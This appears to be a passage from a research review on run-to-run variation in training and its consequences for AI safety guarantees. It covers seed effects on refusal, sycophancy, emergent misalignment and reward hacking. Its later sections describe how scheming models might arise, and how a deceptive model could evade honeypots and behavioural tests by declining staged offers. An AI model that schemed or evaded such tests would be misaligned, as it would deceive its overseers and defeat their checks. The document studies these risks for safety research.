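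Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks made no training errors, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. They ended up about as accurate as networks trained from a standard random initialization. Gradient descent moved away from typical solutions towards better ones that take up little of the volume of networks that fit the training data.

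Guess and check takes so many attempts that these experiments had to be very small. The largest training set that Peleg and Hein used for it had 32 images, and someone labelling 32 images from two classes by tossing a coin would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. The advantage of SGD at that size may not persist when the data constrain the network more tightly.

### Opposite effects of width and depth

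Peleg and Hein found that increasing width improved SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check. Increasing depth made guess and check worse, and either worsened SGD or left it unchanged. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studied the effects of width and depth in a model simple enough for proofs.

Their model has to reconstruct a hidden matrix W* from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. It represents its guess as a product of d matrices,

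W = W_d W_(d−1) … W_1

where d is the depth and the size of the inner matrices is the width. A more general version applies an activation function between the multiplications. The hidden matrix has low rank, which means that a few patterns generate all its rows. A rank-one matrix, for example, has rows that are all multiples of a single row. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit them, and a learner does well only if it favours matrices of low rank.

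By the first theorem, guess and check gets worse as width increases, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. The theorem covers linear networks and networks with other activation functions satisfying σ(−x) = −σ(x). As width grows, the entries of W become independent normal variables with the same variance. The training loss depends on W only in the measured directions, and the test loss only in directions at right angles to them. These components of W are independent when its entries are independent normal variables with equal variance, so fitting the measurements well gives no information about the test loss. By contrast, a theorem from earlier work shows that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the hidden matrix in a two-layer linear version, given suitable measurements.

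Random sampling can fail completely on matrix reconstruction and still work well on images, because the inputs differ. This is consistent with Mingard's results, in which the Gaussian process, which also describes an infinitely wide network, generalised well on MNIST. In matrix reconstruction, each column of W is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Two such inputs have nothing in common, so their outputs are unrelated under the wide network's prior. Two pictures of a seven share many pixels, so their outputs are correlated.

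By the second theorem, the probability that guess and check fails shrinks in proportion to 1/d as the depth d grows. The theorem assumes linear networks, normalised products and a hidden matrix of rank one. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because each multiplication stretches some directions more than others and the most stretched direction comes to dominate. Depth therefore makes the prior favour matrices that are close to rank one, as the hidden matrix is, which may be why the result is the reverse of Peleg and Hein's. Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends in small experiments, including some with an activation function that the theorems do not cover.

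### Measuring volumes without guessing

Physicists' methods for counting the arrangements of particles with a given energy can also estimate volumes of parameter space far too small to find by random sampling. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that separates points on a spiral. It defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with a given training and test performance. Among networks with no training errors, those in the region of highest entropy had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

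Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to several tasks. At low training loss, networks that generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD usually occupied the largest volume. The advantage was larger in narrower networks and, in one example, disappeared in wide enough ones, which agrees in direction with Alexander's first theorem.

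Gradient descent can do worse than random sampling. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that optimisers can become trapped in solutions that fail to generalise, even though high-entropy solutions generalise well. The paper compares this to cooling a liquid so quickly that it turns into glass instead of crystallising.

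Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these results with Peleg and Hein's. They suspected that the size of the training set made the difference and tested sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with ten classes. Every weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so a volume is simply a number of networks. Let g(A, Q) be the number with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

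1. Begin with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. The search therefore tends to move towards combinations that seem rare.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than 1, which discourages the search from returning.
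5. Once the search has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue. Stop when the factor is almost exactly 1.

Common combinations need a larger penalty than rare ones before the search visits them all equally often, so the final estimates are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues ran several searches over overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks between them. The longest took 645 hours. Among networks that fit all the training images, random sampling would almost always give the test accuracy with the highest count.

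They compared this accuracy with that of networks trained by full-batch gradient descent and by SGD, in both cases using a method adapted to binary weights. The table gives the results for the simplest of their three architectures.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
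| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The gap between gradient descent and random sampling shrank in all twelve comparisons, which cover all architectures, data sets and both kinds of training, as the number of examples rose from 30 to 300. Between 300 and 600 examples, it shrank in eight and grew in four, though some of these changes are small compared with the variation between training runs. At 600 examples, random sampling was still 5.4 to 13.5 points behind.

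A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of their error rates changed in different directions on the two datasets. For the architecture in the table, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST as full-batch gradient descent when both used 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. The ratio also rose for the other two architectures on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

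A smaller gap does not necessarily make trained networks more typical of random ones. As the training set grew, the counts of random solutions became more concentrated around the most common accuracy. A network five points above that accuracy at 600 examples could therefore be rarer among random solutions than a network ten points above it in a less concentrated distribution.

Data size may explain some, but probably not all, of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Yang's experiments used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein's, but also different tasks, some of which involved predicting numbers instead of classes. The trend is at least consistent with Mingard's finding that P_B and P_OPT match more closely with more data. Nobody has made a comparable measurement on a large language model.

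### From common functions to rare ones

Even where sampling and training agree well on average, they agree on the functions that both find often. In the main MNIST experiment, which drew a million networks by each method, the functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.96% of the sampling probability and 97.70% of SGD's. About 23,000 of the million trained networks therefore computed functions that random sampling never produced. If the two distributions had been the same, the leftover shares would have been about equal, but SGD's was more than fifty times as large.

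Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure P_OPT for functions with many errors and only conjecture that it falls off as steeply as P_B. Small discrepancies between the two could grow large for these functions. SGD's average error was 1.17 times that of sampling. If SGD misclassified every image 1.17 times as often as sampling did, a function with one error would be 1.17 times as likely under SGD as under sampling, relative to the function with no errors. For a function with twenty errors, the factor would be more than 20.

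This calculation assumes independent errors, which is reasonable for ordinary test images but not for a network that has learned a different rule. McCoy's BERT models that relied on word overlap misclassified nearly all the sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Multiplying the error rates for each sentence would make such models seem almost impossible, but different seeds produced them regularly. These models would not have looked unusual in a comparison restricted to ordinary test sentences.

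Random and trained solutions can also differ in ways that no fixed test set reveals. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled from high-entropy regions with networks trained by AdamW on modular arithmetic. Both generalised, but after memorising new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task while the trained ones dropped to about 75%.

A match on common functions is good evidence about what most runs will do on familiar inputs. For a function that occurs once in a million runs, even a million training runs and a million random samples would yield about one example each, too few to tell whether training makes the function ten times more likely than random sampling does. If a fault appears only on inputs outside the test set, faulty and sound networks can count as the same function, and P_B and P_OPT can then agree perfectly even though training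 produces faulty networks far more often than random sampling does.

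## Safety-related behaviour measured across training runs

A safety guarantee would cover traits such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, gives in to a user who pushes back, or cheats on its tasks. Fully trained networks with different seeds usually have almost the same accuracy on ordinary tests, but these traits may vary more between seeds.

### Proofs of robustness

Software can prove one such trait directly. An image classifier is robust at an image x if no small change to the pixels alters its answer. With f(x) for the class that the network chooses and ε for the largest change allowed to any pixel, the condition is

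f(x₀) = f(x) for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopping each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran a verifier on 100 test images for each network. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because of the stopping rule, but robustness varied much more. At ε = 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

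Luck with the test images cannot explain a spread this wide. If the outcomes on 100 images were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points. Le and Cao also split the images into halves, as Jordan had done for accuracy. Networks with many proofs on one half also had many on the other, with a correlation of about 0.96 or higher.

The results were weaker on a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars. The standard deviation reached 11.8 points at one value of ε but was between 4.9 and 6.3 at the other five, not far above what independent outcomes could produce. The correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31. In both tasks the verifier had five minutes per image, so a missing proof can mean that the network is not robust on that image or that the verifier ran out of time.

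### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two language models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) on each of two harmless instruction data sets. They used five seeds for each pairing of model and data set, and counted how many of 440 harmful requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

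In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that models fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the case with the largest difference, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Part of that gap comes from the test, because assistants usually choose their words partly at random, and the same model can refuse a request and then fulfil it on the next attempt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a model by a single response to each request misclassifies 7.6% of requests. If outcomes on the 440 requests were independent, this randomness alone could give a standard deviation of about 2 points, and five runs would typically span 4 to 5 points. The 9-point gap exceeds that, but it is the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues measured. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for the direction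 of the effect than for large differences between seeds.

Those seeds changed only the fine-tuning. The pretraining run appears to matter more. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that agreement in refusal between models is 0.984 when they share a pretraining run, 0.811 when they share only the data, and 0.779 when they share neither.

### Six endings to one pretraining run

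Two models can also refuse equally often and still respond differently to further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested this in four steps:

1. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and forked it into six branches.
2. They trained each branch on a final window of 500 million tokens, about 1% of what it had already seen. The windows held general web text, web text chosen by a different filter, discussion of norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.
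3. They gave every branch the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 example conversations, some of which teach refusal.
4. They gave every branch the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers. The method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.

The preference pairs reward helpfulness, so any loss of refusal in step 4 is a side effect. With R for the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, Lu and colleagues define this loss as

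E = R(after step 3) − R(after step 4)

After step 3, the web-text and safety-text branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following, with the safety branch refusing slightly less often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch, averaged over three sets of requests, so the safety branch ended with the higher rate.

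The two branches may have learned to refuse in different ways, but Lu and colleagues did not find the mechanism. They ruled out the explanation that preference training had barely changed the safety branch, because the parameters of both branches moved about equally far.

The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Lu and colleagues rewarded both branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The branches reached similar accuracy (59.4% and 58.7%), but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. In a repeat of the preference experiment on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, it fell by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 points in the safety branch, although those branches were less closely matched beforehand.

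Extra training on other respectable text did not have the same effect as training on the safety text. The differently filtered web text and the mathematics gave no protection, while synthetic educational text helped on some requests. The discussion of norms gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

Each result averages three seeds, and in the main comparison the overall losses had standard deviations of only 0.8 and 0.1 points. But these seeds cover supervised fine-tuning, preference training and evaluation, so they don't measure how much the result would change with the text of the 500-million-token window in another order, or with a new run of the pretraining before it. Some of the differences among the six branches could therefore be specific to single runs, though the Pythia result makes this an unlikely explanation for the protection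 that safety text gave.

### The same text in two orders

To separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of its position in training, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the differently filtered web text. One branch received the safety text last and the other received it first. The table shows how many points each branch's refusal rate on the three sets of harmful requests fell during preference training.

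| Text after the fork | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| General web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

Putting the safety text last reduced the average loss by 15 points. The two branches had the same architecture, starting checkpoint and data, so those three things alone do not determine the distribution of results. A simple rule, such as giving recent text more weight, might explain the difference. A developer who repeated only the later stages with new seeds would get very consistent results and could easily miss the effect of the earlier choice of data order.

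The effect depends on the size of the window relative to earlier training. When Lu and colleagues forked the same pretraining run later and kept the window at 500 million tokens, the advantage of safety text over web text shrank:

| Tokens before the fork | Window as a share of earlier training | Advantage of safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
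| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

The middle figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. Smaller windows at the earliest fork showed a similar pattern, with a clear effect at 50 million tokens and almost none at 5 million. A window of 500 million tokens would therefore probably have no noticeable effect in a modern pretraining run. A final stage making up 1% of such a run might have one, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

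The retained refusal is not simply a gain in safety, because the OLMo safety branch also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier that rated the harm in the models' answers found at most a weak difference between the branches.

### Which questions make a model give way

Averages can hide differences in sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured it across 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. In their test, the model sees a short moral account and a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", which the researchers wrote but present as the model's own. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark. The effect of pressure is how much more often the model abandons the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral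 remark.

They measured this effect for 240 accounts. Its average is the amount of yielding, and the list of 240 separate effects is what they call the item map. To find where a released model's map came from, they tried to predict it from earlier checkpoints and from sibling models, which start from the same pretrained base but go through different post-training. They scored each source by

I = 1 − SSE(profile + map) / SSE(profile)

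where SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors on accounts left out of the fitting. The profile records how the source answers without pressure, so I measures what its reactions to pressure add. A score of 0 means they add nothing, and a score of 1 means they remove all the remaining error.

Models trained from the same base give way on different questions when the user states an opposing opinion. Across six released models that had siblings (other models trained from the same base), the checkpoint from each model's own preference training scored 0.85 to 0.98 in this setting. The best sibling scored at most 0.44, and the shared base at most 0.15. For Tülu-3 8B, an open assistant model, the checkpoint from its own preference training scored 0.85 and a sibling scored 0.19.

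A model's own checkpoint unsurprisingly scores high, since it is the model's direct ancestor and little training separates the two. The low scores for siblings are more informative, but they don't measure seed variation, because the siblings had different post-training data and methods, and Huang and Cai did not repeat one recipe with several seeds. How much the pattern changes also depends on the training route. In five models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, the base predicted much more of the final pattern, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94.

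A list of weak points that an auditor finds in one model transfers poorly to others. When Huang and Cai used earlier models to predict which accounts Tülu-3 70B would yield on most, predictions from its preceding checkpoint were right 90% of the time, while those from a sibling model were right 50% of the time.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each. They scored alignment from 0 to 10 on the models' completions of neutral sentences, then subtracted the score after training on insecure code from the score after training on secure code, so a larger difference means more misalignment. The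 table shows the five models with a statistically significant difference on at least one seed. Asterisks mark the significant differences.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the first two models as consistent and the other three as inconsistent. This overstates the role of the seed, because two results can barely differ even when only one is statistically significant. The two seeds differed more for DeepSeek-V3.1, a "consistent" model, than for any of the inconsistent ones. Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models. By chance alone, the same seed would give the larger effect every time in one case out of 16, so this may be a coincidence, or seed 200 may have produced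 an unlucky order of examples for all five models.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Training lasted about 40 steps, and models usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping early could avoid the problem. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 based on the first run would have stopped the second too late.

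Other evidence suggests that the outcome is partly settled before fine-tuning starts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested several learning schedules to see whether any led to a different solution, and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. A model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning also predicted its alignment scores on those questions afterwards.

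### When reward hacking takes over

Chance plays a larger role in reinforcement learning, because a model can only be rewarded for something it happens to try. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A hack may be very rare at first, but each rewarded instance makes the next one more likely, so its growth compounds, much as the growth of the weights does in the two-feature model. A few chance hacks early in a run could therefore make hacking the dominant behaviour considerably sooner.

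In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks, in 325 runs on programming problems with scoring that a model could exploit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each of eight recipes, then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe with the largest difference. The hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of onset, since a model that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach it.

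The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. It began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders, perhaps because correct answers became rare later and competed less with the hacks. Under four orders that Deng and colleagues designed to delay hacking, it began 96.6% later, on average, than under four ordinary ones.

This is weaker evidence against a fixed posterior than the order control on refusal. In reinforcement learning, a new order changes what the model generates and therefore what it learns from, so the two orders don't share a fixed training set S.

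Deng and colleagues could nevertheless predict much of the variation without following every parameter. Their simulator stores three probabilities for each problem: that the model will answer correctly, hack, or do something else. At every step it draws a batch of answers B from these probabilities S and updates them by a rule of the form

S_new ∝ α(B) ⊙ S + β(B)

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, β adds new ones, and ⊙ means that each probability has its own multiplier. They fitted α and β to ten runs of a smaller model. For new recipes, the simulated median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The simulator does follow training step by step, as claim (c) requires, but in a drastically simplified form.

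If every run would eventually start reward hacking, the seed affects only when it starts. The timing still matters when developers stop training after a fixed number of steps, because only some runs will have started hacking by then.

### Misalignment and ability in the same runs

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between a safety-related trait and an ordinary ability. The researchers tested whether a model could learn bad behaviour in one setting without showing it elsewhere. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a specially marked context. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for dangerous advice in that context, and tested how it behaved outside it.

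Misalignment outside the context stayed low in every run that used documents covering three kinds of unsafe behaviour. It spread in at least one run with each of the other sets of documents, and in at least one run with a simpler method that relied on instructions in the prompt. Misalignment appeared at widely different times across seeds.

In a second experiment, the training also rewarded following precise formatting instructions, and this ability rose steadily in every run. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that an average over seeds describes instruction-following well but can combine qualitatively different outcomes for misalignment. A developer who tracked instruction-following to check whether training was consistent could have missed the variation in misalignment. However, this contrast comes from an artificial case, because the training deliberately rewarded dangerous advice.

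Seeds can also change whether a model's written reasoning affects what it does, which matters when that reasoning is monitored for signs of trouble. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured this dependence in three runs with each of two rewards. The runs rewarded for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, which differ even in sign, and those rewarded for faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages for the two rewards differ by less than 0.06, while the accuracy runs span 0.18. With only one run per reward, a researcher could have concluded that either reward was better, depending on the seeds.

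Changing the training recipe can still affect behaviour more than changing the seed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared misalignment in groups of models that had learned to reward hack, with four or five runs per group, and counted each run as one observation. The overall scores of runs that included fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not overlap with those of either of two groups that relied on prompts instead. *Shallow Beliefs* also warns that error bars computed by pooling test results across runs can understate the variation between runs.

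### Deceptive motives

No study has measured deceptive motives across seeds. The tests used by Schreiber and Goldstein and by O'Brien and colleagues include questions about deception, but they score only what a model writes. Runs with identical scores could therefore have different motives.

Measuring motives directly would require a method that identifies a model's goals from its internals and works equally well on every run. Researchers do not yet agree on how to match even simple features across runs. Lu and colleagues matched two branches on refusal, but the branches still differed in a way that no test done before preference training had revealed.

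## What run-to-run variation does to a guarantee

Since nobody can yet read a model's motives from its internals, a developer who wants assurance about them has to argue from the training process. The argument assigns a probability to each model that training might produce and concludes that a bad one is very unlikely. Let Q be the assumed distribution over models, such as the posterior P(f|S), and let B be the set of models that the developer counts as bad. The guarantee is then

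Q(B) ≤ δ

where δ is a small number, say one in a million. But real training draws models from its own distribution P, which earlier sections called P_OPT, and the developer's actual risk is P(B). How far P(B) can exceed δ depends on how P and Q differ.

### Three bounds on the risk

One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of models. B is one of those sets, so

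P(B) ≤ Q(B) + TV(P, Q) ≤ δ + TV(P, Q)

A limit on ratios is more useful. If P never gives a model more than K times the probability that Q gives it, adding up over the models in B gives

P(B) ≤ K Q(B) ≤ Kδ

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers use to compare the predictions of two language models, can also compare two distributions over whole models. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a general inequality that covers this case. The proof has two steps:

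1. Ignore everything about a model except whether it is bad. Discarding information cannot increase the divergence, so with p = P(B) and q = Q(B), p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(P‖Q).
2. The sum p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never less than −ln 2, and (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − q)] is never negative. The left side is therefore at least p ln(1/q) − ln 2.

Since q is at most δ, rearranging gives

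P(B) ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln 2) / ln(1/δ)

The table shows how a guarantee of one in a million changes. Divergence is measured in nats, the unit used when logarithms are natural.

| Difference between P and Q | Upper bound on the risk | Multiple of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | about 0.01 | 10,000 |
| No model more than K = 100 times as likely | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Divergence of 1 nat | about 0.12 | 120,000 |

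A training process can easily reach the total variation bound. Suppose it follows Q exactly in 99% of runs and produces a bad model in the other 1%. Every good model is then 1% less likely than under Q, a difference too small to notice in a plot of function probabilities. But bad models are about 10,000 times as likely as the guarantee allows.

The divergence bound is not much of an exaggeration either. By the exact inequality in step 1, a divergence of one nat allows up to 9.5% of runs to be bad, and a divergence of only 0.01 nats still allows 0.16%, or about 1,600 times δ. A developer can't easily make up for the mismatch with a stricter δ, because keeping the risk below 1% at a divergence of one nat would require a δ of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

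Only the ratio bound ensures that a small risk stays small, but it requires knowledge of the models that are hardest to observe. In the MNIST experiment of Mingard and colleagues, SGD matched random sampling well on common functions. But SGD put 2.3% of its probability on functions that sampling never produced, and sampling put 0.04% on functions that SGD never produced. These shares suggest a total variation distance of at least roughly 0.02. If we know only that distance, a guarantee of one in a million weakens to about one in fifty.

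These are worst cases, and real training may well produce fewer bad models than Q implies, but a close match between P and Q on common functions doesn't show whether it does. A guarantee would only require showing that training does not favour bad models as a class by more than some known factor, not that P and Q match everywhere. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem because they do not assume that training draws models from the prior, but they limit only average error on data like the training data, so they guarantee nothing about a model's motives.

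### How many clean runs it takes

A developer could instead assume no Q at all and train the model many times. If a share p of all runs produce bad models, n independent runs will all be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
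| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 3 million | one in a million |

Ten runs of one model is a lot for pretraining research, but even if none of the ten is bad, a quarter of all runs could still be bad.

The table's bounds also require a test that catches every bad model. If the test catches only a share s of them, the correct bound is the table's bound divided by s. If s is one half, the upper bound after ten clean runs is 52%. If s is one fifth, ten clean runs don't rule out that every run is bad, because ten bad models would all pass about 11% of the time.

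For deceptive motives, s could be close to zero. In his later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith says the most central difficulty is that developers cannot safely and directly test whether they have got an AI's motivations right. Hubinger expects honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, to expose some early deceptive models but to stop working once models get better at recognising them. If so, the same number of clean runs would justify less confidence in a more capable model.

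The runs must also be independent. Suppose that a tenth of pretraining runs produce a base model from which all post-training goes wrong, and the rest produce one from which none does. Ten forks of a single pretraining run will then all have the same outcome, and 90% of the time they will all be clean. Ten separate pretraining runs would all be clean only 35% of the time. As evidence about pretraining, the ten forks count as only one run, so if they are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%. They are a fair sample for a narrower claim about further post-training of the same base, and a developer who has already chosen a base may need only that claim.

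### Guarantees for a particular ordering

If the probabilities of training outcomes depend on the order of the data, each ordering o has its own distribution P_o. A guarantee must then hold for the ordering the developer uses, or for the worst one. A low average risk across orderings is not enough, because a thousand orderings with an average risk of one in a million could include one with a risk of one in a thousand.

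The average is the right figure when the developer draws a fresh random shuffle for the next run, but not when the developer chooses the order, for example by using a curriculum or putting safety text at the end of pretraining.

Two commenters on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* disagreed over an example. One described a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learning to separate toy data. An L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, was active for only about the first 100 steps, but the network kept an unusual decision boundary for at least 5,000 steps after that. The commenter argued that nearly every random initialisation could lead to the same result, and that a simple nudge might still produce an outcome that would otherwise occur once in 10¹⁵ runs, which takes about 50 bits of selection (2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵).

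The other commenter accepted that such nudges probably exist but would not call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference as long as training runs as usual. A guarantee derived for the usual process would still hold, but it would not cover a run in which a developer adds the penalty for 100 steps, because K could then be as large as 10¹⁵.

### The share of bad runs and the deployed model

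Users all interact with copies of one model, which comes from a single training run. If 1% of runs produce a faulty model, there is a 1% chance that every copy has the fault, which is different from 1% of conversations going wrong.

Developers also rarely deploy a run picked at random. Suppose a developer trains n models and keeps the one with the highest score. In the worst case, any bad model among them wins, so the risk of deploying one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. If 1% of runs are bad and the developer trains ten, the risk is 9.6%. Discarding models that fail a test raises any model's probability by at most a factor of 1/a, where a is the share of all runs that pass. Selection is thus one of the few departures from a distribution for which K is known.

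Whether selection helps depends on which models pass the tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for harmful behaviour. An AI that only wants reward will accept and be detected. An AI that must be deployed to carry out its long-term plans has a reason to decline, so it is less likely to be detected.

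Suppose one training run in ten produces a bad model, and a test fails 80% of bad models and 5% of good ones. A model that passes then has a 2.3% chance of being bad. If bad models pass as often as good ones, the chance stays at 10%, no matter how strict the test seems.

Evidence about the finished network can make it unnecessary to settle the question of P and Q. For example, a proof that an image classifier is robust holds for that network regardless of how it was trained. No comparable proof exists for motives, which is why people still argue about what training tends to produce.

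### Whether the path makes scheming likelier

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a model that understands its training process and seeks high reward so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Carlsmith considers both the possibility that the training path matters to scheming and the possibility that it does not.

The path of training would not affect the final model if training strongly favoured one kind of model and could always reach it. For example, a model might acquire a long-term goal early on and start scheming. Further training could then turn it into a model whose only goal is reward, because such a model uses no computation on long-term plans. If training favoured simple goals strongly enough, it could instead turn a reward-seeking model into a schemer.

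Carlsmith guesses that the path matters, and that scheming is more likely if it does. He thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, so a direct comparison of finished models would favour non-schemers. The most likely way for training to produce a schemer is then to reach a suitable goal early and get stuck there. He cites the effects of curricula and of pretraining before fine-tuning as evidence that order matters. He counts the results of Mingard and colleagues as weak evidence against path dependence, along with the common view that gradient descent in high-dimensional spaces can usually find a path to whatever model it is biased towards.

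Carlsmith gives two accounts of how a model could become stuck. In the simpler one, the model happens to develop an ambitious goal that extends beyond the current episode, the period of activity for which training rewards it. Once it understands its situation, it starts scheming to protect that goal. Carlsmith thinks the appearance of such a goal is one of the weaker parts of this account. Training does not reward the pursuit of power beyond the episode, and developers can penalise it within the episode while the model does not yet understand enough to hide it. But they may not think of every goal that needs correcting, or know when the model begins to understand its situation. A model pretrained on a large amount of text may already be close to that understanding, and goals can also form after the model reaches it.

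In the other account, gradient descent can turn the model's existing goal into one that motivates scheming, so that goal does not have to arise by accident. When the model comes to understand training, it probably still gets less than the maximum reward by pursuing its current goal, and gradient descent will change that goal in whatever way is easiest. So many different goals can motivate scheming that one of them is likely to be close to the goal the model already has. For example, a model that wants gold coins in this episode becomes a schemer if gradient descent makes it want them forever.

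The main objection to this account is that gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the reward. Slightly lengthening a goal's time horizon may bring no benefit until the model has a complete plan for scheming. Carlsmith finds this objection fairly strong but is unwilling to rely on it.

He also replies that earlier training has moved the model towards the right goal. If it has learned to collect round gold objects instead of gold coins, narrowing that goal to coins may be as easy as extending its time horizon. A real network also probably has many tangled habits that all concern the current episode, and redirecting them towards the distant future would take more work than adjusting a single goal.

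Hubinger argues that deception is easier to reach because the alternative route is long, with many small corrections. Carlsmith does not see why gradient descent could not skip these corrections and go straight to a non-scheming goal that earns full reward.

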